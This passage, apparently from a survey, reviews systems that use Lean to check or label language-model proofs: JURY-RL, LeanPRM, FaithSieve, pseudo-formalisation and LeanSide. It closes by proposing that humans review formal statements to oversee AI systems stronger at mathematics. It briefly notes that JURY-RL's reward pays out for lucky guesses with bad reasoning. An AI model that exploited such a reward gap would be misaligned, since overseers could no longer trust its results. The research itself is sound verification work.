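Lean's approval did not guarantee a correct answer either. When Chen and colleagues compared the verdicts with the answer key, 84.5% of the answers accepted by the Lean pipeline were correct, against 75.9% of those accepted by a language-model judge. They attribute the pipeline's errors mainly to the translation and the check on it. The reward also applies to the whole solution even though Lean has proved only the answer, so a lucky guess with bad reasoning gets the full reward.

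A first-order prover applies its inference rules to the same clauses that its heuristic ranks. In JURY-RL, however, a model must first write the statement that Lean checks, so the formal check depends on a learned judgement that may be wrong.

### Labels from Lean for a verifier that reads prose

Lean can also help train a verifier that works without it. Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026) did this in *LeanPRM*, which uses Lean to label the steps of ordinary written proofs. A Claude model writes each proof as numbered sentences and pairs every sentence with a piece of Lean code for the same step. The researchers don't show the model Lean's response, because if they did, it would correct the mistakes they want to label.

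Lean checks the code in order. Steps before the first failure get the label "correct", and the failing step and all later steps get "incorrect". For example, the student wrote that 4 is even "by the rule about adding ten". If the Lean code applies that rule, Lean reports an error at that step, even though the conclusion is true.

Lean code can fail even when the mathematics is right, for example because of a wrong command name. When the code fails, a second model call reads the error message and judges whether the error is in the mathematics or in the code. It can try once to fix a coding error without changing the argument. If the code compiles, this call checks that the sentences and the code express the same mathematics.

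To test the labels, the researchers had another Claude model judge a sample of the proofs without seeing how they were labelled. It disputed one of the 52 proofs labelled correct and found no error in 20 of the 47 labelled incorrect. Many of the doubtful labels came from four types of failure that related more to Lean than to mathematics, such as asking an automatic command to do more than it could. Between 77% and 93% of the steps flagged for these reasons looked sound, so the researchers removed every proof whose first failure was one of these types.

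That did not remove all the wrong labels. For each of the two most common types of mathematical error, the judge considered 13 of 30 flagged steps sound. Lean's acceptances are therefore much more reliable labels than its rejections. An acceptance can still be wrong, because a powerful Lean command could prove a true conclusion even when the text's argument for it is faulty. The researchers also found one proof labelled correct that contained `sorry`, the placeholder Lean accepts in place of a missing proof.

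The final collection has 10,634 proofs with about 152,000 labelled steps. The researchers used it to train a 4-billion-parameter verifier that reads only prose. For a flawed proof, the step-labelling part of the reward is the share of correct steps the verifier identifies multiplied by the share of incorrect steps it identifies, so this part is zero if the verifier marks every step as correct.

After training with Lean, the verifier labelled every step correctly in 74.7% of 200 held-out proofs, up from 48.2%. Training the same model on PRM800K, a large set of human labels for solutions to short-answer problems, gave 60.3%. The Lean-trained verifier also did better on three of four outside tests. It did eight points worse on the fourth, ProcessBench, perhaps because a valid step can count as correct there even if its justification is missing. The researchers didn't train on the same proofs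 labelled by a language model, so some of the gain may come from the kind of proof rather than from Lean.

The improvement was small when the verifier chose among proofs. Given 16 attempts at an Olympiad problem, it picked a correct one 35.9% of the time, compared with 32.4% for random choice.

LeanPRM reverses the arrangement in a prover. The logic helps train the learned score, which then makes the decision. No formal check runs when the verifier grades a new proof, so it can accept any kind of error it has not learned to recognise.

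### Lean results as evidence for a learned judge

Another approach runs Lean on parts of the proof under review and gives the results to a learned judge. In *FaithSieve*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) do this to find the first wrong step in a written proof. A language model splits each step into smaller moves and records what is known and what remains to be proved before and after each one. The splitting matters because if a written proof goes from A to B and then to C, a Lean proof that A implies C would not show that either move is valid.

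The model then picks out the suspicious moves, about a third of them, and writes down what would have to be true for each to be valid. Other parts of the system translate these claims into Lean and search for a proof, or for a disproof if a claim looks false. If the search runs out of time, the claim counts as undecided. The system reports the earliest step with reliable evidence against it. If no step has such evidence, a language model makes the decision based on all the evidence.

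Before a Lean result counts as evidence, a model scores how faithfully the Lean statement expresses the claim. The score is

√(match of assumptions × match of conclusion) × overall match,

where each part runs from 0 to 1. A statement with the right conclusion but only half of the assumptions scores at most 0.71.

Using GPT-5.4, FaithSieve correctly identified the first wrong step, or the absence of one, in 81.4% of 350 Olympiad proofs. GPT-5.4 scored 72.3% when asked directly. Splitting each proof and reviewing the parts without formal checks scored 73.4%, and adding Lean results with a looser faithfulness test lowered the score to 70.9%.

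The faithfulness test misses many errors. Two experts reviewed 135 Lean statements and judged 115 faithful and 20 unfaithful. The test had accepted 105 of the faithful statements but also 13 of the unfaithful ones. It is unclear how such a weak test could improve the final result by ten points. The system also uses the test's feedback to revise its statements, which may account for some of the benefit.

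The errors that remained were not the ones that formal evidence might be expected to leave:

| Proofs and system | Correct proofs judged wrong | Wrong proofs judged correct |
|---|---|---|
| Olympiad, GPT-5.4 asked directly | 33 of 153 | 8 of 197 |
| Olympiad, FaithSieve | 14 of 153 | 8 of 197 |
| University, GPT-5.4 asked directly | 22 of 130 | 4 of 70 |
| University, FaithSieve | 9 of 130 | 6 of 70 |

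FaithSieve more than halved the number of false rejections but did not reduce false acceptances. This is probably because Lean is used only on steps that already look suspicious, so a Lean proof can clear a suspected step, but Lean can't catch an error that nothing has flagged. False acceptances were already rare, probably in part because GPT-4o, a much older model, wrote all the proofs. Subtler errors from a stronger model might go unnoticed more often.

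In FaithSieve, Lean doesn't check steps with low suspicion scores, whereas a sound prover requires every step to follow its inference rules, whatever score the step gets.

### Systems that make a proof easier to judge

Pseudo-formalisation, the modular method of Barkallah and colleagues, goes further and uses no formal checker. Its modules imitate a formal proof, including the rule against circular dependencies between modules, but a language model checks the reasoning in each one.

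Barkallah and colleagues prove that if every module is short and uses only a few others, the amount of text a model needs to read for each check doesn't grow with the length of the proof. This could help, because language models tend to do worse on long inputs. However, the theorem doesn't show that the model will judge a module correctly.

On the proofs from First Proof's second round, one run of the method found 66% of the errors that referees had identified, while a direct request found 54%. With either approach, about three quarters of the reported errors were real. On research papers, even eight runs missed roughly 40% of the known errors. A model can repair an error while rewriting the proof, miss it in the module, or dismiss it as minor when combining the reports. Unlike a prover, the method has no separate logic to catch these mistakes.

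*LeanSide*, by Guo, Kothari and colleagues (2026), brings back the formal check and asks the student who wrote the proof to confirm what the check covered. The tool is for undergraduates who don't know Lean. A student types a proof or uploads a photo of a handwritten one, and language models translate it into Lean. Beside each step, the student sees a plain-language explanation of how the system interpreted it. Claims that Lean has verified appear in green, and claims that failed appear in yellow with an explanation.

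Guo and colleagues argue that users can trust this feedback only after confirming that the system formalised the reasoning they intended. Otherwise the translation might correct a flawed argument without the student noticing, and Lean would accept a proof that the student didn't write.

Confirming the interpretation is much easier than checking the Lean code, but it isn't foolproof. A model also writes the plain-language version, which could describe what the student meant instead of what Lean checked. Assumptions always appear in green because students may assume whatever they like, so a green line is not necessarily true. Students may also abandon a sound argument, because a correct step turns yellow if the translation or the proof search fails.

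### Checking the question and leaving the answer to Lean

Students who use LeanSide have to judge whether the system interpreted them correctly, while Lean checks the mathematics. The same division of labour could help people oversee AI systems that are better at mathematics than they are. People would check that the formal question is the right one, and a formal checker would verify the answer.

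The main argument for reviewing formal statements rather than written proofs is that a statement doesn't get longer or harder to read when a more capable system proves it. A more capable system can produce longer arguments and subtler mistakes, which makes a written proof harder to referee.

Results from JURY-RL suggest how much the human check could help. About 155 of every 1,000 answers that its Lean pipeline accepted were wrong. If all these errors came from bad translations, and people reading the statements caught nine in ten of them without rejecting any good translations, about 16 wrong answers would remain among 861, or less than 2%. The readers would have to check 1,000 short statements but none of the proofs.

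The proposal works only where people can write the question formally, and gaps in the formal libraries still prevent this for much of research mathematics. People who can't read Lean would also need a plain-language version like LeanSide's, and would then depend on the model that wrote it. A formal check of the answer would also leave any accompanying written proof unchecked, as in the Navier-Stokes dispute.

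A failed search is also weak evidence that an answer is wrong. Even at the end of the JURY-RL run, the search found no proof for 29% of the proposed answers to competition problems, and more than half of the timed-out proofs that Milikic and colleagues resolved were valid. Discarding unproved answers avoids false acceptances but wastes correct work, while grading them with a learned verifier brings that risk back.
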